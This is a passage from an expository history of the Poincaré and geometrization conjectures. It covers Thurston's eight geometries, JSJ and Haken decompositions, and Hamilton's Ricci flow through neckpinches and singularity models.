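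Recognising the sphere can be harder in higher dimensions than in dimension three. According to *The Unsolvability of the Homeomorphism Problem* (2026), no algorithm can decide whether a given manifold of dimension five or more is the sphere, and for the 4-sphere the question is open. Smale's proof uses the extra room in higher dimensions, but it assumes that the manifold is simply connected, and the difficulty lies in checking this. Any group with finitely many generators and relations can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold of dimension four or more, and no algorithm can decide whether such a group is trivial. In dimension three, far fewer groups occur, and in the 1990s Hyam Rubinstein and Abigail Thompson found an algorithm that recognises the 3-sphere.

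Smale, Stallings and Freedman generalised the conjecture to higher dimensions, and each of their proofs needed more room than a 3-manifold has. The other way to generalise it was to stay in dimension three and drop the assumption that every loop can shrink to a point.

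## The 1970s to 1982: Thurston's conjecture about all three-dimensional spaces

In the 1970s, the American mathematician William Thurston conjectured that every closed 3-manifold, whether or not its loops can shrink, can be cut in a standard way into pieces that each have one of eight geometries. This was an unusual proposal for a topologist, since exact distances traditionally belonged to geometry, as Bonahon explains in *The Hyperbolic Revolution* (2023). Thurston wrote in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that most topologists of the time thought of hyperbolic geometry as an arcane side branch, and that the conjecture went against thirty years of trends in their field.

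The conjecture builds on two theorems about how to cut manifolds up, one for cuts along spheres and one for cuts along tori.

### Cutting along spheres

To form the connected sum of two 3-manifolds, we remove a ball from each and glue the resulting boundary spheres together. Joining a manifold to a 3-sphere gives back the same manifold, because a 3-sphere with a ball removed is itself a ball, which fills the hole. The 3-sphere behaves like the number 1 in multiplication. A 3-manifold is prime if, whenever we write it as a connected sum of two manifolds, one of them is a 3-sphere.

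Mathematicians break a manifold into prime pieces by cutting it along an embedded sphere that separates it into two parts, neither of which is a ball. They close each part with a ball and repeat the process. Kneser proved in 1929 that this process always stops. In 1962, Milnor proved that the prime pieces are the same whichever spheres one chooses, just as a whole number has only one factorisation into primes.

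Milnor's uniqueness theorem is about orientable manifolds, and from here on "manifold" means an orientable manifold. This excludes no case of Poincaré's conjecture, which is about simply connected manifolds. A loop that swaps left and right can never shrink to a point, so every simply connected manifold is orientable.

### Cutting along tori

A prime manifold can still be too complicated to have a single geometry. The next simplest surface to cut along is a torus, but cutting along most tori doesn't help. If we thicken a knot in the 3-sphere into a tube, the surface of the tube is a torus that divides the 3-sphere into a solid ring and a complicated remainder. De Freitas and Ramos (2022), in *Geometrization in Geometry*, give this as an example of an artificial decomposition, since the 3-sphere is the simplest closed 3-manifold and needs no cutting.

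To exclude such cases, topologists cut only along incompressible tori. A torus is incompressible if no embedded disc in the manifold meets it exactly along the disc's boundary, in a loop that cannot shrink to a point on the torus. The surface of the knotted tube fails this test, because a small loop around the tube bounds a disc inside it. Using the methods that Papakyriakopoulos introduced for Dehn's lemma, topologists can prove that a torus is incompressible exactly when every loop on it that can shrink to a point in the manifold can also do so on the torus. In algebraic terms, the fundamental group of the torus, which consists of pairs of integers, is then a subgroup of the fundamental group of the manifold.

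In the late 1970s, William Jaco and Peter Shalen, and independently Klaus Johannson, proved the theorem now called the JSJ decomposition, after their initials. It applies to every prime closed 3-manifold except one, the space of pairs made of a point on a sphere and a point on a circle. In any other prime closed 3-manifold, a finite, possibly empty, family of disjoint incompressible tori cuts the manifold into pieces. Each piece is Seifert fibred, meaning that circles fill it in a regular way, or atoroidal, meaning that any incompressible torus in it can slide to the boundary. The smallest such family is unique up to sliding.

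Thurston (1982), in *Three Dimensional Manifolds, Kleinian Groups and Hyperbolic Geometry*, points out that there is only one way to glue in a ball to close the hole left by a cut along a sphere. A solid ring would close the hole left by a cut along a torus, but there are infinitely many ways to glue it in and no reason to prefer one, so Thurston left the torus boundaries open.

### The eight geometries

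The third part of the conjecture is that we can give each piece a metric that is the same everywhere, so that a small region around any point matches a small region around any other without distortion. The metric must also be complete, meaning that a traveller can continue in any direction forever without reaching an edge. If a piece has torus boundaries, we remove them and let the metric stretch endlessly towards where they were.

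We can make any such space from a simply connected model space X. The flat torus, for example, comes from the plane if we treat two points as the same whenever they differ by a whole number of steps across and a whole number of steps up. In general, we take a group Γ of rigid motions of X in which only the identity leaves any point fixed, and treat two points as the same whenever a motion in Γ takes one to the other. We write the result as X/Γ, and its fundamental group is Γ.

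There are only three models for surfaces: the sphere, the plane and the hyperbolic plane. Thurston proved that there are exactly eight for 3-manifolds. His list excludes models that never produce a manifold of finite volume, and it doesn't count a model separately if it is just another model with some of its symmetries ignored.

| Geometry | Description | A closed 3-manifold that has it |
|---|---|---|
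| Spherical (S³) | Positive curvature, the same in every direction | Poincaré's homology sphere |
| Euclidean (E³) | Flat | The three-dimensional torus |
| Hyperbolic (H³) | Negative curvature, the same in every direction | A solid dodecahedron with opposite faces glued after three tenths of a turn |
| S² × ℝ | A sphere in two directions, a straight line in the third | Pairs of points, one on a sphere and one on a circle |
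| H² × ℝ | A hyperbolic plane in two directions, a straight line in the third | Pairs of points, one on a two-holed surface and one on a circle |
| Universal cover of SL₂(ℝ) | A twisted form of H² × ℝ | All positions and directions of a small arrow lying on a two-holed surface |
| Nil | A twisted form of flat space | A torus with a circle attached at each point, with a twist |
| Sol | Stretches one direction and shrinks another as one moves along the third | A thickened torus with its ends glued by a stretching map |

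The two dodecahedral spaces, Poincaré's and the hyperbolic one, show how the gluing determines the geometry. In an ordinary dodecahedron, neighbouring faces meet at an angle of a little less than 120 degrees. Gluing opposite faces with a tenth of a turn brings the edges together in threes, so each angle has to be 120 degrees to make a full 360. Solids in spherical geometry have wider angles than flat ones, and a spherical dodecahedron of the right size has angles of 120 degrees. Gluing with three tenths of a turn brings the edges together in fives, so each angle has to be 72 degrees, and only a hyperbolic dodecahedron has angles that small.

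The twist in Nil appears in the fundamental group. The three-dimensional torus has three basic loops, a, b and c, and the order in which we follow them makes no difference, so aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = 1. In the simplest Nil manifold, a and b run around the two-dimensional torus, c runs around the attached circle, and aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = c. A traveller who follows the border of the square returns to the same point on the torus but has gone once around the circle.

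For Sol, we can glue the ends of the thickened torus with the matrix whose rows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). This matrix stretches the torus by a factor of about 2.62 in one direction and shrinks it by the same factor in another. The gluing preserves no metric on the torus, so lengths have to change gradually from one end to the other.

Most of the eight geometries are rare. Only six closed orientable manifolds are flat, and only two have the geometry S² × ℝ. Thurston regarded hyperbolic geometry as by far the most interesting and complex of the eight, and thought that the other seven, including the spherical geometry of the 3-sphere, arose only in exceptional cases.

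### The exact statement

Thurston's own wording in 1982 was brief: the interior of every compact 3-manifold "has a canonical decomposition into pieces which have geometric structures". Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of Thurston's Geometrization Conjecture*, had to be more explicit, because they were writing for Lean, a computer system that checks every step of a proof. For closed manifolds, their version amounts to this:

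*Every closed orientable 3-manifold is a connected sum of finitely many prime 3-manifolds. Each of these contains a finite, possibly empty, family of disjoint incompressible tori such that, after cutting along them, the interior of every piece has a complete metric modelled on one of the eight geometries. Hyperbolic pieces have finite volume.*

Other authors use slightly different conventions. De Freitas and Ramos require every piece to have finite volume. A thickened Klein bottle, which can be a piece of the JSJ decomposition, has a flat metric of infinite volume but none of finite volume, so they cut along the Klein bottle itself instead of the torus around it.

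Cutting along tori is essential because some prime manifolds have no single geometry. We get one by removing a thickened figure-eight knot from each of two 3-spheres and gluing the remainders, which are both hyperbolic, along their torus boundaries. Kominers describes the conjecture to general readers as a claim that every closed 3-manifold is a connected sum of eight types of prime manifold, which is false if taken literally, with each type having one of the eight geometries.

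### How Poincaré's conjecture follows

Let M be a simply connected closed 3-manifold, and suppose that the geometrization conjecture is true.

1. Write M as a connected sum of prime manifolds M₁, …, Mₖ. The fundamental group of a connected sum is the free product of the groups of its parts, and each part's group survives inside it. The group of M is trivial, so the group of every Mᵢ is trivial too.
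2. No Mᵢ contains an incompressible torus. The fundamental group of such a torus would sit intact inside the group of Mᵢ, and a trivial group has no room for pairs of integers.
3. The family of tori in each Mᵢ is therefore empty, so Mᵢ is a single piece and has one of the eight geometries. In other words, Mᵢ is X/Γ for one of the eight models X.
4. The group Γ is the fundamental group of Mᵢ, which is trivial. No two points of X are treated as the same, so Mᵢ is X itself.
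5. Mᵢ is closed, so it is finite in extent. Seven of the eight models go on for ever. The only finite one is the 3-sphere, so every Mᵢ is a 3-sphere.
6. A connected sum of 3-spheres is a 3-sphere, so M is a 3-sphere.

These steps are easy if we assume the conjecture, and Thurston's *Hyperbolic Structures on 3-manifolds, I* (1986) covers the argument for a prime manifold in one sentence. All the difficulty is in proving the conjecture, which step 3 uses to put a metric on a manifold about which we know almost nothing. The derivation also uses very little of the conjecture, since we only need to rule out the tori and seven of the geometries.

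### Finite fundamental groups: two conjectures in one

Nearly the same argument works if the fundamental group of M is finite rather than trivial. A free product of two non-trivial groups is infinite, so at most one prime piece can have a non-trivial group. A finite group cannot contain the infinite group of pairs of integers, so there are again no tori. The quotient of an infinite model by a finite group is still infinite, so the model must be the 3-sphere. Thurston's conjecture therefore implies that every closed 3-manifold with a finite fundamental group has spherical geometry. This statement, called the elliptization conjecture, combines two separate claims.

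Suppose that the fundamental group of M has n elements. Then a simply connected space, the universal cover, lies over M with n points above each point. Because n is finite, the universal cover is a closed manifold, and Poincaré's conjecture implies that it is the 3-sphere. *How to see the eight Thurston geometries* makes this point too. M is therefore the 3-sphere with its points identified in groups of n, but the maps that carry each point to its n − 1 partners might not preserve distance. According to the spherical space form conjecture, a suitable homeomorphism turns all these maps into rigid motions of the round 3-sphere. The round metric then passes down to M.

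For Poincaré's homology sphere, n is 120. Its universal cover is the 3-sphere divided into 120 dodecahedra, and the rigid motions can carry any dodecahedron onto any other.

Neither conjecture implies the other. Poincaré's conjecture identifies the universal cover but does not determine the maps, while the space form conjecture is about maps of the 3-sphere and would make sense even if other simply connected closed manifolds existed. Thurston and others had made progress on the closely related Smith conjecture, which concerns symmetries of the 3-sphere that leave some points fixed and return every point to its place after finitely many repetitions. They proved that if such a symmetry preserves orientation, its fixed points form an unknotted circle and it is equivalent to a rigid rotation. The proof relied partly on Thurston's theorem about manifolds with boundary, which they could use after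 removing a tube around the fixed circle. The maps in the space form conjecture have no fixed points, so there is no such circle. According to Kominers, the case of constant positive curvature remained intractable until the end of the century.

### Haken manifolds

Two or three years after making his conjecture, Thurston proved it for a large class of manifolds, the Haken manifolds. This proof was his main evidence for the conjecture. A 3-manifold is Haken if it is prime and contains a two-sided incompressible surface other than a sphere, where incompressible is defined as it is for tori. Every prime manifold with a boundary is Haken, apart from the ball. So is every prime closed manifold with infinite first homology, which means that some loop never bounds a surface however many times we repeat it.

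*Thurston's hyperbolization theorem: a closed Haken manifold has a hyperbolic metric if and only if its fundamental group contains no copy of the pairs of integers.*

Together with older results about Seifert fibred pieces, this proves the geometrization conjecture for all Haken manifolds. It also implies that the space around a non-trivial knot in the 3-sphere is hyperbolic unless the knot lies on the surface of an ordinary torus or winds inside a tube around another non-trivial knot. Robert Riley had conjectured this after constructing examples by computer, and Thurston said Riley's work motivated him to prove the theorem.

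The proof depends on Haken's way of cutting up these manifolds. If we cut a Haken manifold along an incompressible surface and keep cutting what remains in the same way, we eventually have only balls left. Thurston started with the balls and reversed the cuts by gluing the surfaces back together, finding a hyperbolic metric at each stage.

The hard part is making the metrics match along the seams. George Mostow proved that a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold has only one hyperbolic metric, so we could not adjust it to fit. But a piece whose boundary surfaces have two or more holes has a whole family of hyperbolic metrics, one for each shape we choose for the boundary. The chosen metric determines what shape a neighbouring piece would need to fit against it. The gluing instructions carry that shape across the seam, where it becomes a new choice of shape for the boundary. If the new shape is the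 same as the one we chose, the metrics on the two sides agree and join into a single hyperbolic metric.

Thurston had to prove that such a choice exists. Repeating the process could distort the shapes without limit. In the 1986 paper he ruled this out for pieces whose boundary is incompressible and which contain no essential cylinders (roughly, tubes that run from boundary to boundary and cannot slide into the boundary). He showed that the set of all hyperbolic metrics on such a piece is compact, so any sequence of them has a subsequence that converges to another hyperbolic metric.

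A thickened surface is full of such cylinders, so Thurston needed a different argument for the manifolds made by gluing its two ends together. When he first heard someone suggest that the theorem might be true, he immediately thought of these manifolds as "obvious" counterexamples. He later proved that, for a surface with two or more holes, the result is hyperbolic unless some number of repetitions of the gluing map can be deformed to the identity, or the map carries some family of separate, unshrinkable loops to itself.

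Mathematicians soon accepted and used the theorem, though by Thurston's account in 1986 relatively few had learned the proof. Others later published complete versions.

The theorem could not help with Poincaré's question, for the same reason that Haken's and Waldhausen's earlier work could not. It also could not help with the rest of the elliptization conjecture, which concerns manifolds with finite fundamental groups. An incompressible surface has an infinite fundamental group, so none of these manifolds is Haken. Thurston wrote that the surfaces were useful for the proof but intuitively seemed to have little to do with why hyperbolic metrics exist. In 1994, with the general conjecture still open, he thought it unlikely that anyone would prove it by extending his argument, and he expected a general proof to make his own obsolete.

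### Evidence beyond Haken manifolds

Other evidence came from Dehn surgery, which Bing had used in his search for counterexamples. This means drilling tubes out of a space and gluing solid rings back in differently. Thurston proved that if the space left after drilling is hyperbolic, we can exclude a finite number of gluings for each tube so that every remaining combination gives a hyperbolic manifold. Many of these manifolds are not Haken. Since every closed 3-manifold can be made by surgery on a set of loops in the 3-sphere that leave a hyperbolic space when drilled out, Thurston concluded that in some sense most 3-manifolds are hyperbolic.

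The exceptions matter for Poincaré's conjecture because a simply connected closed manifold is never hyperbolic, so any counterexample would have to come from one of the combinations that the theorem leaves out. To study some of these, Thurston took manifolds made by gluing the ends of a thickened torus together, did surgery on a loop that crosses the torus once, and wrote a program to look for hyperbolic metrics. The results suggested which surgeries gave hyperbolic manifolds, and he then proved by hand that the others had different geometries. For some sets of loops, he could find the geometry of every manifold that surgery produces. This directly tested Poincaré's conjecture in those families, because a simply connected manifold other than the 3-sphere would have appeared as a manifold with no geometry.

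### A more productive guide

Thurston presented the conjecture in April 1980 at a symposium on Poincaré's mathematical legacy, and published the paper in 1982. He did not expect his conjecture or Poincaré's to be settled quickly, but hoped that his would be "a more productive guide to research on 3-manifolds" than Poincaré's question had been. He reasoned that it applied to every 3-manifold, so there were many examples to try, and finding the geometry of any one helped in understanding that manifold. A mathematician who heard him lecture in Bangor recalls in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) that he gave the same motivation there. In 1986 Thurston suggested more bluntly that Poincaré's conjecture had probably been too narrow a goal, and that many good mathematicians had worked on it without learning much about 3-manifolds.

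This is fair to the question but a little unfair to the people who worked on it, since Thurston's own proof for Haken manifolds relied on tools developed from Dehn's lemma. But having many examples was clearly an advantage. Someone working on Thurston's conjecture could compute a new case, see which geometry appeared and look for a pattern, whereas someone working on Poincaré's could examine only simply connected manifolds, and every one that anybody managed to identify was the 3-sphere.

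Thurston's 1982 paper ends with 24 questions. Question 1 is whether all 3-manifolds have decompositions into geometric pieces. This includes the Poincaré conjecture, which is not listed separately. Question 2 is whether every finite group of symmetries of a 3-manifold is equivalent to one that respects its geometry, which includes the space form conjecture. In question 4, Thurston calls for a complete theory of hyperbolic Dehn surgery, which he saw as a possible way to settle question 1. About ten of the questions concern Kleinian groups, the groups of motions of hyperbolic space that produce hyperbolic manifolds. In three, he asks for computer programs or tables, and in question 23 he asks for a proof that the volumes of hyperbolic manifolds are not all rational multiples of one another. By 2012, mathematicians had settled all but two of the questions.

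Question 16 is whether every hyperbolic 3-manifold, or more generally every 3-manifold whose universal cover can shrink to a point, has a finite cover that is Haken. A positive answer looks like a way to extend the Haken case to the general one, because one could apply the hyperbolization theorem to the cover and learn a great deal about the original manifold. But Thurston saw little prospect of finding such covers without first knowing that the manifold was hyperbolic. He was right about the order, since Ian Agol answered the question in 2012, after Perelman had proved geometrization, with a proof that starts from a hyperbolic metric. This approach would not have settled the Poincaré conjecture anyway, because a simply connected manifold has no covers except itself.

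Earlier in his career, Thurston had proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a manifold into layers, that other people left the subject. With 3-manifolds he put more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and he sent his lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Looking back in 1994, he was glad he had neither published a finished theory that nobody else could use nor kept his discoveries to himself, "perhaps with the hope of proving the Poincaré conjecture".

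The new evidence for Poincaré's conjecture was mostly indirect, since most of Thurston's theorems were about manifolds with infinite fundamental groups. However, in a footnote to the 1982 paper, he announced that he could prove his own conjecture for every prime manifold with a symmetry (other than the identity) that fixes at least a curve of points. This ruled out any prime counterexample to Poincaré's conjecture with such a symmetry. Poincaré's conjecture remained open for simply connected manifolds without one, but a counterexample among them would also have violated Thurston's conjecture, which held in every case anyone had worked out. This gave mathematicians a reason to believe Poincaré's conjecture that did not depend on failed attempts to prove or refute it.

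Thurston's conjecture also suggested what a proof of the Poincaré conjecture might look like. Topologists had been trying to find embedded discs or simplify gluing diagrams. If Thurston's conjecture was true, every simply connected closed 3-manifold had a round metric, and finding that metric would show that the manifold was the 3-sphere. Thurston built metrics by first cutting the manifold along a surface, but these manifolds had no suitable surface. A proof would need some way to start with an arbitrary metric on the whole manifold and improve it.

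## 1982 to 2001: Hamilton's Ricci flow

In 1982, the American mathematician Richard Hamilton, then at Cornell University, published an equation that changes any metric on a closed manifold over time and tends to even out its curvature. He used this equation, now called the Ricci flow, to prove that a closed 3-manifold with a metric of positive Ricci curvature also has a round metric. Over the next two decades he worked out a plan for applying the flow to every closed 3-manifold but could not complete it.

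### The equation

At a point of a 3-manifold, any two perpendicular directions determine a plane. The shortest paths that leave the point along this plane form a small surface, and the curvature of the plane is the curvature of that surface at the point, as defined in the first section. The Ricci curvature in a given direction is the sum of the curvatures of two perpendicular planes that contain that direction, which is twice the average over all the planes that contain it. In a 3-sphere of radius 1, every plane has curvature 1, so the Ricci curvature is 2 in every direction.

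Hamilton's equation is

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g),

where g is the metric, t is time and Ric(g) is the Ricci curvature of g. Lengths shrink in directions where the Ricci curvature is positive and grow where it is negative.

Hamilton got the idea from a colleague at Cornell, James Eells, who with Joseph Sampson had used a similar equation to deform maps between manifolds into a standard form. In a 2022 interview reproduced in MacTutor's *The Ricci Flow and the Poincaré Conjecture*, Hamilton recalled trying to copy their method by minimising the size of the metric's first derivative. This failed because the only first derivative that does not depend on the choice of coordinates is always zero. He then asked what equation the method would have produced if it had worked. It would have set the rate of change of the metric equal to some combination of its second derivatives, and the only such combinations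 with a geometric meaning are curvatures. The Ricci curvature has the same number of components as the metric, while the full curvature has too many and the scalar curvature, a single number at each point, has too few. His first version ran backwards in time because it had the wrong sign, so he added a minus sign. The physicist Daniel Friedan found the same equation independently while working on quantum field theory.

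The equation resembles the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = Δu, where u is the temperature and Δu measures how far the average temperature just around a point exceeds the temperature there. The hottest point has cooler surroundings, so it cools, and the coldest point warms. Khan notes that in suitable coordinates the Ricci curvature is −½Δg plus terms with fewer derivatives. Multiplying by −2 gives Δg plus terms with fewer derivatives, so the metric changes roughly as a temperature does.

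### Spheres, flat tori and hyperbolic manifolds

The metric of a round 3-sphere of radius r is r² times the metric of the sphere of radius 1. Its Ricci curvature, measured in the same way as the metric, is twice the metric of the unit sphere, whatever the radius. (A larger sphere curves less, but its steps are longer by a factor that exactly compensates.) The equation therefore reduces to

d(r²)/dt = −4, so r² = r₀² − 4t,

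where r₀ is the starting radius. A sphere of radius 2 begins with r² = 4. At time ¾ its radius is 1, and at time 1 it vanishes. Its curvature, 1/r², rises from ¼ to 1 over the first three quarters of its life and then to infinity in the last quarter.

A flat metric has no Ricci curvature, so a flat torus never changes. A hyperbolic metric with curvature −1/r² has negative Ricci curvature, so it expands, and r² grows by 4 per unit of time. If r is 2 at the start, it is 4 at time 3 and 8 at time 15. The manifold expands forever, and its curvature approaches zero.

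None of these metrics changes shape. To compare shapes rather than sizes, mathematicians often rescale the metric as it evolves so that the total volume stays constant. With this rescaling, the metrics on the round sphere and the hyperbolic manifold stay constant too.

Hamilton and Bennett Chow proved that, after rescaling, the flow turns any metric on a closed surface into one of constant curvature, as the comparison with heat suggests. The mathematician Richard Bamler points out that their proof used the uniformization theorem, and that the flow gave an independent proof of that theorem only after later work by Xiuxiong Chen, Peng Lu and Gang Tian.

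### Where the comparison with heat fails

Curvature under the Ricci flow spreads out as heat does, but it also reinforces itself. Khan compares it to the equation ∂u/∂t = Δu + u². If u starts at 1 everywhere, there are no differences to diffuse, but the u² term makes u grow as 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1.

In three dimensions, we can write the corresponding terms explicitly. At each point there are three perpendicular planes whose curvatures, K₁, K₂ and K₃, determine all the others. Apart from diffusion, K₁ changes at the rate

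2(K₁² + K₂K₃),

and the other two follow the same rule with the labels exchanged. For the round sphere, all three equal K and the rate is 4K², which agrees with the formula for r² above. Curvature becomes infinite if this growth outpaces diffusion, as it does when the sphere vanishes.

### The theorem of 1982

Hamilton (1982), in *Three-Manifolds with Positive Ricci Curvature*, proved that this growth is harmless if the Ricci curvature is positive everywhere at the start. The whole manifold then shrinks to a point in a finite time, and if we rescale it to keep its volume constant, its metric converges to one of constant positive curvature. Together with the classification of such manifolds, this gives the following result, which Hamilton (1986), in *Four-Manifolds with Positive Curvature Operator*, restated before proving a version for dimension four:

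*A closed 3-manifold that has a metric of positive Ricci curvature is the 3-sphere or a quotient of it by a finite group of rigid motions without fixed points.*

The proof follows the curvature rather than the metric itself. Order the three curvatures so that K₁ is the largest and K₃ the smallest.

1. Positive Ricci curvature stays positive. The smallest Ricci curvature at a point is K₂ + K₃, and the formula above gives its rate of change as 2(K₂² + K₃²) + 2K₁(K₂ + K₃). If K₂ + K₃ ever fell to zero, the second term would vanish and the first could not be negative. Diffusion cannot lower a minimum either, so the Ricci curvature never crosses zero.
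2. The three curvatures at each point become more nearly equal in proportion. If they are 3, 2 and 1, for example, they grow at rates of 22, 14 and 14. The largest is growing at about seven times its own size per unit of time and the smallest at fourteen times, so the smallest catches up. Hamilton proved that as the curvature becomes infinite, the differences between the three become negligible beside their size.
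3. The curvature at one point becomes close to the curvature at any other. Hamilton showed this by bounding how fast the curvature can vary across the manifold.
4. The sum K₁ + K₂ + K₃ becomes infinite in a finite time. If it is at least ¾ everywhere at the start, this happens no later than time 1, which is exactly how long the round sphere of radius 2 lasts.

The manifold becomes rounder as it shrinks, and the rescaled metrics converge to a round one. In a review quoted by MacTutor's *Richard Streit Hamilton*, Jerry Kazdan observed that most of the arguments use only the classical principle about hottest and coldest points, but that the proof of convergence is delicate and special to dimension three. One reason is that in dimension three the Ricci curvatures determine all the sectional curvatures. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the Ricci curvatures in three perpendicular principal directions, then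 the plane perpendicular to the first direction has sectional curvature K₁ = (R₂ + R₃ − R₁)/2, and similarly for K₂ and K₃. In higher dimensions, different sectional curvatures can give the same Ricci curvatures.

Hamilton had read this fact in a textbook by Luther Eisenhart, and it helped him decide to start with dimension three. He recalled in the 2022 interview that the usual advice would have been to try surfaces first and give up if that failed, but he did not want to spend time reproving a century-old theorem. He later called the choice a lucky guess, because positive Ricci curvature is a stronger condition in three dimensions than positive curvature is in two.

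For a simply connected manifold, the theorem gives Poincaré's conclusion, but only if the manifold has a metric of positive Ricci curvature. In 1982 nobody could show that such a metric always exists, and we know it now only because Poincaré's conjecture has been proved.

The theorem was therefore narrow, but the method was general. Hamilton proved in the same paper that the flow has exactly one solution from any starting metric on any closed manifold, and that the solution continues until the curvature becomes infinite somewhere. His proof of the theorem does not use loops. It covers both the 3-sphere and its quotients and gives them round metrics directly, so it settled both halves of the elliptization conjecture for manifolds of positive Ricci curvature.

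### Neckpinches

Without the assumption of positive Ricci curvature, one part of a manifold can become singular while the rest stays smooth. The standard example is a 3-sphere shaped like a dumbbell, which Bamler describes as two round spheres joined by a neck.

The middle of a long neck is nearly a cylinder, with an ordinary sphere as its cross-section and a straight line as its length, which is the geometry S² × ℝ from Thurston's list. In an exact cylinder of radius r, the Ricci curvature along the cross-section is 1/r², rather than the 2/r² of a 3-sphere, because planes containing the lengthwise direction are flat. The squared radius therefore falls by 2 per unit of time. In a dumbbell whose ends are roughly round with radius 2 and whose neck has radius ½, the ends would last until time 1 if each part evolved on its own, but the neck would pinch off at time ⅛.

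A real neck flares out towards its ends, so it also has negative curvature along its length, which works against the pinching. For example, the three curvatures in the middle might be 4 across the neck and −1 in each of the two planes that contain its length. The Ricci curvature is then 4 − 1 = 3 across the neck, so the neck narrows, and −2 along it, so the neck gets longer. The growth formulas give a rate of 34 for the curvature of 4 and −6 for each curvature of −1. The positive curvature grows faster in proportion to its size, so the neck looks more and more like an exact cylinder as it closes.

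A two-dimensional dumbbell does not pinch. The lecture *The Poincaré Conjecture* points out that the cross-section of its neck is a circle. A circle has no intrinsic curvature to make it shrink, so only the negative curvature of the flared neck remains, and this makes the neck widen.

The outcome for a three-dimensional dumbbell depends on the radii of its neck and two ends. If the neck is nearly as wide as the ends, the whole manifold becomes convex and shrinks to a round point, as in Hamilton's theorem. If the neck is much narrower, it pinches. In borderline cases between these two, one end shrinks into the neck just as the neck closes, and the singularity forms at a rounded tip. Mathematicians expected neckpinches for many years before Sigurd Angenent and Dan Knopf constructed the first rigorous examples on a closed manifold, a family described in *An Example of Neckpinching for Ricci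 Flow on Sⁿ⁺¹*.

The dumbbell is a 3-sphere with a badly chosen metric, so the flow can become singular even on the manifold that Poincaré's conjecture is about. A proof that starts with an arbitrary metric on an unknown simply connected manifold therefore has to deal with singularities.

### The plan of surgery

Hamilton planned to stop the flow just before a neck pinched, cut the neck along a spherical cross-section, glue a rounded cap onto each end and restart the flow on what was left. This procedure, called surgery, topologically undoes a connected sum, which is the first step of Thurston's decomposition, so a neckpinch might show where to cut the manifold.

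If a manifold is simply connected, so is every piece that surgery produces. According to MacTutor, Hamilton said in a 2006 talk to the London Mathematical Society that he hoped finitely many surgeries in a finite time would leave a collection of round spheres. The original manifold would then be a connected sum of 3-spheres, which is a 3-sphere. For a general manifold, the flow might never end, and mathematicians would also have to understand what the pieces look like after a very long time.

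In 1997 Hamilton carried out surgery in full for a class of four-dimensional manifolds whose curvature satisfies a positivity condition. *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* (Cao and Zhu, 2006) uses the same method of cutting and capping in dimension three.

### What Hamilton was aiming at

Accounts differ on whether Hamilton invented the Ricci flow to prove Poincaré's conjecture, Thurston's, both, or neither. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Richard Hamilton*, which explains his 2003 research award, says he conceived the work as a way to approach both conjectures, and Khan also describes the 1982 paper as the start of a programme for both. The journalists Sylvia Nasar and David Gruber, whom MacTutor quotes, wrote that in 1982 Hamilton suspected the equation could be relevant to Thurston's conjecture and thus to Poincaré's. The Jagiellonian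 University's *Richard Hamilton* mentions only Poincaré's conjecture, while the Shaw Prize's *Condolence*, published after his death in 2024, says a primary goal was to classify all three-dimensional shapes and "in particular" to resolve Poincaré's conjecture.

Hamilton's recollections suggest a more gradual start. He had begun work on the flow by the mid-1970s, before Thurston's conjecture was widely known, and by his account he was imitating Eells and Sampson and needed an idea for a grant proposal. The proposal failed, and the geometer Shing-Tung Yau later told him that he had thought Hamilton was a madman when he first heard the idea. At the time, using the flow to prove Poincaré's conjecture seemed "nearly impossible" to Hamilton. The 1982 paper opens by announcing the theorem as its goal, and none of its seventeen section headings refers to either conjecture. In 1986 Hamilton extended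 the theorem to dimension four, where neither conjecture applies.

Yau did much to shape the larger plan, which emerged soon after the 1982 theorem. In his response to the 1996 Veblen Prize (in MacTutor's *Richard Hamilton Awards*), Hamilton thanked Yau and Richard Schoen for suggesting the neckpinch and encouraging him to study singularities. Accounts differ on which conjecture Yau had in mind. Cao and Zhu write that shortly after the 1982 paper he recommended the flow as the best way to prove the structure theorem for general 3-manifolds (geometrization). Hamilton remembered Yau pointing out that neckpinches would undo the connected sum and that this could lead to a proof of Poincaré's conjecture. Cao was Yau's student, and Yau had suggested that he and Zhu write their paper, so they were well placed to know his views but were not neutral. The two versions are compatible, since a method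 that found the connected sum of any manifold would be a step towards both conjectures.

By the end of the 1990s Hamilton was certainly working on geometrization. In 1999 he published a study of flows that never become singular and whose curvature, after rescaling, stays bounded for all time. He proved that a manifold with such a flow collapses, converges to a metric of constant curvature, or eventually separates into hyperbolic pieces and a collapsing remainder, with incompressible tori between them. Together with earlier work by Jeff Cheeger and Mikhail Gromov on collapsing manifolds, this implies that Thurston's conjecture holds in each of these cases. A proof of Poincaré's conjecture alone would not need hyperbolic pieces or incompressible tori, since a simply connected manifold contains neither.

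Most likely, therefore, Hamilton found the equation by analogy, without a plan to prove either conjecture, and it became a programme for both in the early or middle 1980s. The statements that he had both in mind from the beginning come from later summaries of his career, but he also gave his own account of the beginning late, forty years after the paper appeared.

### Magnifying a singularity

Surgery requires knowing what a manifold looks like just before it becomes singular. Hamilton compared his method to watching a film of the flow, zooming in on the singularity while slowing the film down. If we multiply lengths by 1,000, we must slow time by a factor of a million, because the flow changes squared lengths at a fixed rate. A neck of radius 0.001 then appears as a neck of radius 1 that evolves at an ordinary pace. Repeating this closer and closer to the singular moment gives a sequence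 of flows whose limit, if it exists, is a model of the singularity. The model has existed for all past time, because the more the film is slowed, the further back it reaches. Diffusion has been smoothing the model's curvature for all that time, so the curvature must be very evenly spread.

In the 1990s Hamilton developed tools to classify these models. One was an inequality for comparing the curvature at different places and times, which built on work by Yau and Peter Li on the heat equation. Another, which Thomas Ivey found independently, works only in dimension three. Under this second inequality, if the most negative curvature at a point is very large, the positive curvature there is larger still, by a factor that grows without limit. After magnification, the negative curvature therefore disappears, and every model has zero or positive curvature. The neck above shows the start of this,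 since its curvature of 4 grew faster in proportion than its curvatures of −1.

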